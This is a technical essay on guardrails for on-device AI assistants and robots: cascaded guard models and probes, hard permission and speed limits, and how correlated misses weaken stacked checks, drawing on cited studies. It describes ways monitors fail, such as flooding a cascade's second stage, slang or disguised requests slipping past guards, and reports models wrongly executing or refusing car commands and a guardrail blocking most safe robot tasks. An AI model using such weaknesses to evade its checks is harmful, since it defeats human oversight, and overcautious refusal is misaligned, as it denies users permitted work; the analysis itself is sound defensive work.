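| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of probe and guard model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues report that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic, but the 0.38% comes from Sharma and colleagues' earlier system. In the newer comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier. Most of the fall therefore came before the cascade. The breach rates are based on few serious breaches: two for the exchange classifier, five for the cascade of guard models and one for the final system. These rates are good evidence that the cascades didn't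 weaken the defence much, but weak evidence that the final system is stronger.

### What carries over to a device

These figures are for data centres, but the same formula applies to a phone, and the first stage still uses most of the compute unless it is a probe. On the hypothetical device from the first section, a guard with 1 billion parameters reads a 700-token conversation in 0.7 seconds and one with 3 billion takes 2.1 seconds. The ratio of compute between them is the same as in Anthropic's first cascade. If the smaller guard escalates 10% of checks to the larger one, the average check takes 0.91 seconds instead of 2.1.

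A cascade doesn't save memory on a phone as it does in a data centre. In a data centre, many users share the second stage, so an operator can buy only enough hardware for the 5.5% of traffic that reaches it. A phone has to hold the entire second stage even if only one request in eighteen reaches it. At 4 bits, the two guards in the example take up 2 GB together, while the larger one alone takes up 1.5 GB. The cascade would therefore save time and energy but leave 0.5 GB less memory for the task model.

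The phone could load the second stage only when needed. With Shieldstral on an iPhone, a verdict then takes about 8 seconds. If the phone escalated 5.5% of requests, the wait would average 0.44 seconds per request, but someone who makes 50 requests a day would wait about 8 seconds almost three times a day.

The share of cases that a probe escalates to the guard model depends on the traffic and the threshold, so a share measured on another system doesn't carry over to a phone. On Anthropic's research data, a similar cascade of probe and guard model used 100 times less compute than running the guard model on everything, which implies that the probe escalated about 1% of cases. On live traffic, the probe in the final system escalated 5.5%. A phone maker would need to measure the share on its own users' requests, in every language the phone supports.

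### A pipeline that starts on the CPU

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade that is closer to what a device could run. A filter first checks the prompt against fixed text patterns. A classifier made of decision trees then scores the prompt by how often certain words and letter sequences occur. If the score is within 0.15 of the 0.5 midpoint, the prompt goes to Mamba-130M, a neural network with 129 million parameters. The filter takes up less than 1 MB, the trees about 120 MB and the network about 520 MB.

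On attacks like those in the training data, only 1.9% of prompts reached the network, but the cascade still took 33 milliseconds on average, compared with 24 for the network alone. The trees needed 49 milliseconds on a CPU, while the network ran on a data-centre GPU. This made c1 larger than c2, so the cascade could not have saved time however few prompts it escalated. It did save money, because CPU time is cheaper to rent than GPU time.

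A device without such a GPU would be in the opposite position. On a server's CPU the network took 1,696 milliseconds per prompt, partly because the software fell back on a slow method of running it. Replacing the GPU time with that figure gives a rough estimate for a device that runs every stage on a CPU:

| Input | Share reaching the network | Average time with a GPU | Estimate with a CPU only |
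|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks and harmless prompts | 1.9% | 33 ms | 65 ms |
| Prompts from unfamiliar sources | 20.3% | 43 ms | 380 ms |
| Toxic and harmless comments | 99.5% | 75 ms | 1,740 ms |

A badly placed margin caused the result in the last row. Only 8% of the comments in that set were toxic, and the trees worked best with a threshold of 0.15 instead of 0.5. A margin of 0.15 on either side of that threshold covers every score from 0 to 0.30, where almost all the harmless comments fell, so the cascade sent nearly every comment to its slowest stage. With a margin of 0.05, the average time on the GPU was 59 milliseconds. The mistake is easy to overlook on a fast GPU, where it adds 16 milliseconds, but on the CPU it would make a typical check more than 25 times slower than on familiar prompts.

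The middle row shows that escalation fails when the trees are confidently wrong. The test set held 3,196 attacks from sources that the trees had not trained on. The network alone missed about 2.5% of them, while the cascade missed 1,910, or 60%, mostly because the trees had confidently scored them as harmless. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 helped somewhat but couldn't catch attacks with scores near zero. The network isn't a good check on its own either, because it stopped 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in that set, while the cascade stopped 7.

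An early stage can also make the cascade perform worse by deciding too many prompts itself. On familiar prompts, the trees alone had an F1 score of 0.968. The full cascade, in which the pattern filter ran first and decided 18% of the prompts, scored 0.911.

Dou and colleagues offer a more principled way to decide when to escalate. They use labelled examples to set a cut-off so that the model's shortlist of plausible answers includes the right one at least as often as a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The cascade accepts the answer if it is the only one on the shortlist and escalates otherwise. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, which an attacker will try to prevent. It also applies to all cases taken together, so if one request in a thousand is harmful, a guard could miss every harmful request and still be right 99.9% of the time. Developers would therefore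 have to set the cut-off on harmful cases separately.

### Adding effort to the same check

The same model can run both stages. The model in *CT0* reads a case once and gives a quick answer, then writes a longer answer only if the case's score is uncertain. When scores between 0.3 and 0.7 counted as uncertain, it wrote longer answers for 15% of the cases, and the accuracy of the quick answers it kept rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. The method doesn't always work. On one task, judging the findings of security tests, the model wrote longer answers for half the cases and still did 8 points worse than if it had used the better of its two modes for every case.

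Claude Code's guard works in a similar way. Both stages read the same text except for the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first's computation. This seems the most practical form of cascade for a phone, because it needs only one set of weights. On the hypothetical device, the 1-billion-parameter guard takes 1.5 seconds if it writes 100 tokens of reasoning every time. If it reasons about only 10% of cases, the average falls to 0.78 seconds.

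Oldfield and colleagues apply the idea to probes. Their probe starts with a linear probe's score, score₁, and can then add terms that capture how activations occur together. If z is the list of activations averaged over the prompt, and training sets each λ and u, the second step is

- score₂ = score₁ + λ₁(u₁ · z)² + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄ · z)²

Later steps add third, fourth and fifth powers. After each step, the probe converts its score into a probability and stops if the result is close enough to 0 or 1. Oldfield and colleagues train one step at a time and leave the earlier ones unchanged, so the probe gives a usable answer wherever it stops. On average, stopping this way came close to the accuracy of the full probe with only slightly more computation than a linear probe.

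Adjusting the number of probe steps to the risk brings little benefit on a phone. For Llama 3.2 3B, all five steps take about 1.6 million operations per prompt, less than a thousandth of what the task model uses for one token, so a designer could run the full probe every time and hardly notice. The extra terms raised that model's F1 score on WildGuardMix from 83.2 to 84.5 but made almost no difference for another model, and Oldfield and colleagues found that adding terms sometimes lowers accuracy. Using a probe to decide when to run a guard model saves far more, because the guard pass takes most of the time.

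### Sending doubtful cases to a server or a person

A device can also avoid storing a large second stage by sending its doubtful cases elsewhere. Google uses such a cascade in its Chrome browser to detect fake technical-support pages. If a page does something suspicious, such as trying to take control of the keyboard, Chrome uses the on-device model Gemini Nano to infer the page's purpose from its content. Chrome then sends the results to Safe Browsing, Google's online protection service, which combines them with other information about the site and makes the final decision.

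For a personal assistant, the main drawback of escalating requests to a server is the loss of privacy. The requests that a guard can't classify confidently are often about health, sex, drugs or violence, which are topics people most want to keep on their phones. Most of these requests will also be harmless. If one in a thousand of all requests is harmful and the device escalates 5.5% of them, at least 98% of the escalated requests are harmless. Sending extracted signals instead of the full text, as Chrome does, reduces the exposure but leaves the server with less information for its check.

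Majhi and colleagues put the typical network delay for a shared guard service at 30 to 90 milliseconds, before any queueing. A mobile connection may be slower, but even a few hundred milliseconds is less than the hypothetical device needs to run a 1-billion-parameter guard. Losing the connection is a more serious problem. If the device then allows doubtful requests, anyone can get past the second stage by switching on flight mode. If it refuses them, the assistant loses some of its ability to work offline, which is a main reason for running the model on the device.

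People approve too many requests to be a reliable last stage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated guard stopped 89%. The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful because they were working on someone else's code in a test environment, but real users also approve 97% of permission requests. If a person makes the final decision and stops only 13.6% of harmful cases, m2 is 86%, and earlier stages can do little to help.

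People pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it asks them to approve, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests asking people rarely and only about decisions that matter. Claude Code asks a person to step in after the guard has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session, and stops the agent if nobody is there to ask.

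### Average load and worst-case load

The main objection comes from real-time engineering, where a system must meet its deadline every time. The formula c1 + e × c2 gives the average time for a check, but a case that the first stage escalates takes c1 + c2, which is longer than running the second stage alone. With the hypothetical device's two guards, the average is 0.91 seconds and the worst case is 2.8. If the device has to meet a deadline, its designers must reserve enough processor time for 2.8 seconds of checking, so the cascade saves no capacity compared with using the large guard every time.

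Doubtful cases also tend to arrive together. A new language, a software update or a dark room can make every input look unfamiliar at once. If ten requests arrive together and the cascade escalates all of them, the checks take 28 seconds instead of the 9 expected from the average. An attacker can cause such a burst, for example by sending emails worded to confuse the first stage. A robot's doubtful cases are most likely to occur in strange surroundings, where a late decision can be most dangerous.

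Defenders can answer that the average still matters on a battery-powered device because energy use and heat build up over many requests. A phone that escalates 10% of its checks uses less battery and stays cooler, even if it occasionally takes longer. For deadlines, they propose a cap on escalation. If the second stage may run at most k times while n cases arrive, the total checking time can't exceed n × c1 + k × c2. With ten requests and a cap of two, the checks take at most 11.2 seconds. Chrome's developers use limits of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying they limit the scam check's GPU use and run it in the background. A scam warning can still help if it arrives a few seconds late, but a check on a bank transfer has to finish before the money is sent.

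A statistical cap is weaker. Dou and colleagues describe C3PO, which limits the chance that a query exceeds a cost budget. Like their own method, C3PO is calibrated on earlier queries, so the limit could fail during a burst of unfamiliar cases, when the device most needs it.

Any cap requires the designer to decide what happens to doubtful cases once the device has used up its allowance. Refusing them by default is safer, because allowing them would let an attacker flood the second stage and then send the real attack. *HydroJEV* (2026) applies a similar principle to screening for attacks and faults in water networks. Its first stage may settle a case only by judging it harmless, and a failed check always goes to review instead of counting as a harmless verdict.

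Refusing by default keeps the miss rate down during a burst but adds false alarms. If the share of doubtful requests rises from 5% to 20% and the cap stays at 5%, the device refuses 15% of requests without running the second check, and most of them are probably harmless. Someone who floods an assistant with odd emails could make it refuse its owner's requests too, unless the owner's requests have their own allowance. These refusals are an annoyance in a chat assistant, but a moving car can't refuse to act, so without a backup controller its designers would have to reserve time for both stages at every decision.

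## The case for limiting what the device may do

A device that can't take certain harmful actions doesn't need to spend compute checking for them. Designers who take this view first ask which harmful actions the product could do without, and then make those actions impossible. If an assistant can spend at most €50 a day, it can't empty its owner's account, however badly the task model misreads a request. In the terms of the previous section, the limit lowers H, the harm a missed case can do. If H falls from €5,000 to €50, running a guard model on the same requests is worth a hundredth as much.

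European machinery law puts the options in the same order. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), whose text Certifico reproduces, requires a manufacturer to first eliminate hazards through the design, or minimise them if that isn't possible. Protective measures against the remaining risks come next, and information for users comes last. A guard model is a protective measure, so a manufacturer should add one only after limiting what the device can do.

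### Lower grades from narrower functions

A limit that reduces a hazard's severity or exposure, or makes it easier to control, can lower its ISO 26262 grade before engineers consider decomposition. Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives a complete one. The vehicle follows a work vehicle along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h, with nobody on board. The worst hazard is that it steers into moving traffic. At first, every part involved in the goal of staying behind the lane marking had a high grade, including the sensors, the control logic and the steering.

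The engineers then added a limit on the steering angle, so a fault can only make the vehicle drift slowly into the next lane, which gives other drivers time to react. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017), which covers the same vehicle, shows that controllability improves from C3 to C1, so the sum of the three ratings falls from 10 to 8 and the grade from D to B. The D grade applies to the steering limit, which only has to compare an angle with a maximum, while the part that interprets camera images needs only a B. Obstacle detection needs only QM, because people can generally avoid such a slow vehicle.

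Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, graded driverless delivery vans in a depot under three sets of limits:

| Safety goal | 10–25 mph, people anywhere | 10–25 mph, restricted access | Under 10 mph, restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit speed and acceleration | C | A | A |
| Depot sensors detect obstacles | C | A | QM |
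| Emergency stop always available | C | A | QM |
| Van detects obstacles itself | B | QM | QM |
| Brakes stop the van fully | B | QM | QM |
| Radio link monitored | A | QM | QM |

Restricting access accounts for most of the reduction, and the lower speed then removes two more grades. The speed limiter still has a grade in the last column because the other low grades depend on it. They also depend on a gate or fence to keep people out, but none of the six goals covers it. A designer who relies on such a limit should grade whatever enforces it.

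### Permissions, limits and confirmations

The simplest limit on a device that runs a language model is a permission list, which names the functions the model may call. Designers can also cap speed, force or payments, require confirmation before irreversible actions, and allow some functions only in certain states of the device. A car might unlock its doors when parked but not on the motorway. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, also lists restricted zones, payload limits and tests of whether the sensor data are reliable enough to act on. These rules apply to the proposed action, so rewording a request doesn't get around them unless it changes the action.

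The task model shouldn't enforce these limits itself. In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 202 voice commands for a car, along with the speaker's role, the vehicle's state and the available functions. For each command, a model could execute it, refuse it, ask for clarification or confirmation, leave it to the driver's manual controls, start an emergency response, or report that the function was unavailable. Llama 3.2 3B, the only one of the five small enough for a typical phone, chose the right response 40% of the time. It executed 6 of the 161 commands it should have handled another way, and refused 17 of the 41 it should have executed. It never chose correctly when the right response was to ask for confirmation or leave the action to the driver.

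The 8-billion-parameter Llama was right more often (61%) but wrongly executed 22 commands. Even the three large commercial models each made two or three such errors. Afroze and colleagues conclude that independent checks of permissions and vehicle state must come between the model and the car. They used written rules to determine the correct answers, so once a model has identified the function the speaker wants, a rule layer could decide many of these cases without a second model.

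*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes this division for in-car assistants. The language model only proposes actions. A separate program checks each draft against the manufacturer's policy and returns specific findings so the model can correct the draft. The policy can include preconditions, required confirmations and things the assistant must tell the driver. Confirmation is a weak limit if the device asks for it often, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands mixed in with routine requests.

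### A stop rule and what it costs

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, derive a rule for a robot arm that works near people. During design, a language model reads ISO 13849-1, a safety standard for machine control systems, and extracts the quantities that a stop condition needs. Engineers then have to verify the result. The language model plays no part while the robot runs. The robot may continue at its current speed only if

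- d ≥ v × T + 1.5 × b

The robot stops if d < vT + b, where d is the distance to the nearest person, v is the highest speed at which the two could approach each other, T is the time from camera exposure to the stop decision, and b is the robot's braking distance. It slows down if the person is in a warning zone just beyond that distance, and works at full speed if the person is farther away.

Suppose the person and the arm can approach each other at 2 metres per second and the arm needs 10 centimetres to brake. The longest T that Huang and colleagues measured was about 58 milliseconds, so the robot has to stop if anyone comes within 2 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.27 metres. Waiting for a 1-billion-parameter guard model to read 200 tokens on the hypothetical device from the first section would add another 0.2 seconds, which would increase the stop distance to 0.67 metres.

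| Step | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rule | 3 | under a microsecond |
| Finding people in one camera image | at most 150 billion | 25 ms |
| Guard model reading 200 tokens | 400 billion | 200 ms |

The time for the stop rule is based on *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which measured less than 0.72 microseconds for a set of rule checks in simulation. On a real robot, passing messages between programs would add about 100 to 500 microseconds per call, still well below the 1 to 10 milliseconds of a typical control cycle for an arm. Language models are far too slow to run these checks within a control cycle. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model on a desktop graphics card typically took 1.26 seconds per turn, and concluded that fixed monitors on the robot must handle anything time-critical.

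The rule in the middle row needs almost no compute, but measuring d takes a neural network that finds people in images. At 20 images a second, this network would occupy the robot's NPU about half the time, whereas a guard model runs only when a command arrives. Limits therefore leave nearly all the compute for the task only if the device needs the measurement anyway or can get it from a simpler sensor.

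Huang and colleagues also use two low-cost boards, each with its own memory and power supply, that process the images independently and monitor each other. If one fails, the other continues to detect people during the restart, which can take 40 seconds. They aimed for Performance Level d, the second-highest of the standard's five grades, but don't claim certification. Their 58 milliseconds is the longest delay they measured in tests of 10,000 runs across three scenarios, not a proven maximum. Because the boards have the same design, both could fail to recognise the same person.

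### Why a bigger text checker can't decide

In a factory, the same command can be safe one minute and dangerous the next. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) studies language models that judge commands to industrial controllers. One of the commands, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", is safe if the light curtain is clear but unsafe if someone has interrupted the beam this sensor uses to detect people.

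In their proof, a model that sees only the text receives the same input in both cases. If it always gives the same answer, it is right once and wrong once. If it allows the command with probability q, the expected number of correct answers is q for the safe case plus 1 − q for the unsafe one, which is again 1. More parameters or longer reasoning can't change this, because the missing information isn't in the text.

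They tested four models on 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combined one command with two machine states that required opposite answers, and the model scored only if it got both right:

| Model | Command only | With safety rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
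| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Models solved a few pairs without the state only because their answers to identical prompts varied randomly. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the problem. Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed everything and was right in 34% of the 50 test cases, while Mistral Small 24B denied everything and was right in 66%. The larger model scored higher only because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe.

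The proof covers only checkers that don't receive the machine's state. Two of the larger models did well once they received it, so a designer could also give the state to a guard model. But the state and the rules were then explicit enough that a simple program solved all 15 pairs. This isn't independent evidence of safety, because the same rules had defined the correct answers. It does show that a few comparisons can replace a 24-billion-parameter model once someone has written the rules down.

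To deny requests outside a permitted range, a model needs only the rules. Adding them raised the number that Mistral 7B denied from 8 of 35 to 32. Text guards are better suited to commands that openly ask to bypass a protection. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 85 of 87 of these, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands. Taukoor and colleagues built the test themselves and gave the models clean, current state values, which a real plant can't always supply.

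### Checking a robot's plan as the model writes it

A rule can also cover a whole sequence of actions. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, use a formal verifier, a program that works through a plan step by step and tests whether each action is allowed and whether the plan reaches its goal. The plans come from reasoning models, which write out their thinking first. The system doesn't wait for the finished answer:

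1. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often marks a change of direction, the system pauses it and has it write down the plan it has reached so far.
2. If the verifier finds the plan valid, the system ends generation and returns that plan.
3. If the plan is safe but incomplete, the model continues from where it paused.
4. If a step breaks a rule, the system adds the verifier's explanation to the model's reasoning. If the same violation occurs at three checkpoints in a row, it tells the model to rethink the whole plan.

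Stopping early helps because models sometimes find a valid plan and then talk themselves out of it. In one of the five planning domains, 84% of the 32-billion-parameter model's failures came after it had already produced a valid plan. These are the averages over all five domains:

| Method | 7B: valid plans | 7B: tokens | 32B: valid plans | 32B: tokens | 32B: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
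| One attempt, no verifier | 10.4% | 2,720 | 82.8% | 1,955 | 132 s |
| Early ending only | 13.0% | 3,075 | 88.6% | 1,920 | – |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 3,953 | 93.2% | 2,337 | 130 s |
| Verifier checks finished plans, up to 3 rounds | 13.6% | 4,861 | 92.6% | 2,290 | 151 s |
| SafeInferCom, up to 3 rounds | 19.6% | 4,463 | 98.4% | 2,119 | 116 s |

Early ending saved the large model less than 2% of its tokens. The full method used more tokens than a single attempt, and it saves compute mainly compared with the method that waits for a complete plan and starts again if the plan fails. The slowest 5% of runs also got slower, from at least 276 seconds to at least 357, which matters for a robot with a deadline.

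The 7-billion-parameter model, the most realistic size for a small robot, benefited least. It used 45% more tokens to raise its success rate by about 4 points. A verifier can keep a robot from carrying out an invalid plan, but if the model finds a valid plan one time in seven, the robot will do nothing most of the time.

In these tests, "unsafe" mostly means that an action is impossible at that point, such as moving a block with another on top of it. The guarantee covers only what is in the task description, not an object that the robot's camera missed. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program without a language model, also solved every problem. Where engineers can describe the task completely, they could use the language model only to interpret the request and leave planning to such a program. Xu and colleagues see more use for their method where no ready-made planner exists. In a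 simulated household, it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20% to 59% but used 3.6 times as many tokens.

### What limits can't cover

A designer can cap an assistant's payments but can't list everything it may say in conversation about subjects like medicines or knives. An assistant restricted to approved replies wouldn't need a language model. Permitted functions can also carry harmful content, because a rule that lets the assistant message the owner's contacts allows threats as well as greetings.

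Physical actions can have the same problem when the danger depends on what an object is. A household robot could pour bleach slowly, within its force limit and inside its permitted zone. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails for simulated household robots. The purely rule-based one, AgentSpec, took almost no time, while the guard models took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task. It also hardly affected normal use: the robot completed 63.8% of safe tasks with it and 64.8% without. But it let through most of the disguised harmful requests.

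RoboSafe has a language model write the safety conditions while the robot works. It stopped far more harmful requests, but it also blocked 91% of safe requests and took 22.8 seconds per task. Huang and colleagues avoid this delay by using a language model only during design, when engineers can review the rule before the robot uses it.

Rules also go out of date. If someone fits a heavier gripper to the arm in the earlier example and its braking distance doubles to 20 centimetres, the robot needs 0.42 metres of clearance, but the old rule still stops it at 0.27. Old data can do the same damage. In an example from *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, an outdated map or a hidden pallet makes a warehouse aisle look safer than it is, and the robot drives on without a sign of a fault. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from US and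 Australian cyber security agencies, lists drifting process models and bypassed safety processes among the risks of AI in industrial control. A rule layer therefore needs an owner who reviews it after every change to the equipment, and it should not act on data that are too old.

The hardest objection to answer is that limits make the device less useful. Stolte and colleagues' vehicle was originally meant to drive around obstacles by using the motorway's right lane. The project dropped this feature because it needed more resources than were available, so a broken-down car on the hard shoulder now blocks the vehicle's path. Graded limits, such as slowing an arm in a warning zone instead of stopping it, reduce the loss somewhat, but any fixed limit will sometimes prevent a safe action.

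### Where limits are enough

A device can rely on limits alone, without a learned guardrail, if it has a short list of functions, reliable sensors for the conditions that make those functions dangerous, and a safe state it can reach quickly. Examples are an industrial controller with a fixed set of commands and its own interlocks, a robot arm behind a light curtain, and a slow van in a closed depot. A car assistant that controls only the music and cabin temperature also qualifies, provided it doesn't hold open-ended conversations. On these devices, the designer can give the task model the memory that a guard model would have taken.

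A phone assistant needs limits on payments and deletions, plus a learned guardrail for what it writes. A household robot that handles arbitrary objects also needs both kinds of protection. For a car in traffic, a speed cap makes crashes less severe, but stopping isn't always safe, so limits would have to work alongside a backup controller.

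## Do the task model and its checks fail independently?

A phone assistant or household robot usually screens a harmful request with several checks, including the task model's own refusals. Another check is worth its compute only if it stops requests the others miss. The number it stops depends on whether the checks fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the odds of a miss by another.

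### What correlation does to the joint miss rate

For any two checks that judge the same cases,

- P(both miss) = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the two checks' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the checks miss independently, 1 if they miss exactly the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the covariance of the two results is P(both miss) − p1 × p2. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)), gives r.

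A guard model that always gives the same verdict on the same text still fails at random in practice, because nobody can predict which texts it will receive. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make this argument for software in general in *Modelling software design diversity*. Miss rates and correlations therefore hold only for a particular mix of inputs, and they can change when the users or their requests do.

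If both checks have the same miss rate p, the formula becomes p × (p + r(1 − p)). The part in brackets is the share of one check's misses that the other also misses. For two guard models that each miss 4% of harmful requests:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of the first guard's misses that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.54% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 1.7% | 58% |
| 1 | 4% | 0% |

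The second guard uses the same compute in every row. On the hypothetical device from the first section, a second 1-billion-parameter guard would take another 0.5 GB of memory and 0.7 seconds per check.

Making the guards more accurate doesn't much increase the share of the first guard's misses that the second one stops. If both improve until they miss only 1%, and the correlation r stays at 0.4, that share rises from 58% to 59%. When miss rates are low, it depends almost entirely on the correlation, much as the benefit of redundant hardware depends on the beta factor.

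A low r can also be misleading, because r can't reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. Suppose one check misses 4% of harmful cases and the other misses 20%, including every case the first one misses. The second check then adds nothing, yet r is only 0.41.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have relied on independent failures in ordinary software too. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the result that most of the programs agree on. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that it was proposed in 1978 and that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

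Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two universities wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

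The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The shared mistakes involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from a shared teacher. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several faults in common with others.

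Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless, and they limited the result to this one application. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests that the application may be close to a worst case. The launch program joins many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition changes the output only when all the others are false. Those inputs are the same for every version, and Bishop estimates that this could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred.

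Later experiments were less open to this effect, but still found that program versions did not fail independently. In a NASA experiment with 20 versions of a navigation program, the average failure rate for a group of three was only 4 times lower than for a single version. In a flight-control experiment with clearer specifications and stricter testing, it was about 13 times lower. Bishop attributes the difference largely to better programs with fewer shared faults.

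Testing can show how much two checks depend on each other only if they fail often enough. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. Guardrails for language models miss one percent or more of harmful cases, so a maker can count the cases that both checks miss. But even if a test of 1,000 harmful cases found none that both missed, it would show only that the joint miss rate is probably below 0.3%.

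### Why hard cases are enough

Programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this with the uneven difficulty of the inputs. In the notation of *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

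- P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

When separate teams draw on the same pool of methods, the probability that their systems both fail on a random input is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. If their failures were independent, it would be only the squared average. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so the systems will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

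The same calculation works for guard models. Suppose that two guards each miss 1% of ordinary harmful requests and half of those written in unfamiliar slang, that a tenth of harmful requests are in slang, and that the guards miss independently within each group. Each guard then misses 5.9% of harmful requests. If their misses were independent overall, both would miss 0.35% of requests, but both miss 2.5%, about seven times as many. The correlation between their misses is 0.39.

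Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. If θA and θB are the difficulties for methods A and B, then

- P(both fail) = average of θA × average of θB + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the second guard handles slang well but misses half of a different tenth of harmful requests, such as those hidden in computer code. Each guard still misses 5.9% of harmful requests, but only 0.11% get past both, less than independence predicts. Bishop describes real cases of such faults in programs for a reactor protection system. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two never failed together.

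A task model and its guard can also have hard cases in common. Nakka and colleagues tested LiteLMGuard with seven task models, and their results allow a rough check. Without the guard, the three task models with the most unsafe responses gave 330 in total, and 10 of these (3%) remained with it. The other four gave 32, and 3 remained (9%). We would expect this pattern if the harmful requests that a safer model fails to refuse are also hard for a guard. Three responses are very weak evidence, though, and all three could come from one request. A maker with a well-trained task model should measure the guard's miss rate on the harmful requests which that model answers, because the rate on all harmful requests may be misleadingly low.

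### One rule layer and four judges

The most direct measurement for current language models is *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). Yang collected verdicts on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as a command that deletes a database. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions a guardrail should block. The verdicts came from a rule layer of 174 text patterns and from four general chat models, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, prompted to act as judges. The judges received each action's text without its human-written description, which often revealed the correct verdict.

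Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The correlation between their misses is therefore about 0.43, and the second judge caught only half of what the first one missed. The rule layer missed 13.4%. It and one of these judges both missed 1.3%, or 7 actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

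Yang converts such results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent checks that would let through as many cases as the real stack does. If g is the geometric mean of the miss rates in the stack, then

- number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Two independent checks would score 2. Two checks that miss exactly the same cases would score 1, or slightly more if their miss rates differ. The table adds the number of language models that have to read each action:

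| Stack | Language models to run | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 2 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Three judges from one company | 3 | 1.5 |
| Four judges | 4 | 1.7 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1 | 1.9–2.1 |
| Rule layer and four judges | 4 | 2.8 |

The last row depends on two joint misses, so it is very uncertain. The other rows suggest that spending spare compute on a second guard model wouldn't help much. Using a judge from another company didn't help much either. When Yang added one from DeepSeek, its pairs with the other judges came to between 1.3 and 1.4 layers.

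The table counts an action as missed if the judge only referred it to a person, whereas the percentages above count referrals as stops. How referrals were counted changed several of Yang's conclusions, because one judge referred 47 of the 560 actions and looked far more accurate when these counted in its favour. The stricter count seems more realistic for a personal device, since the owner would be the reviewer and may well approve the action.

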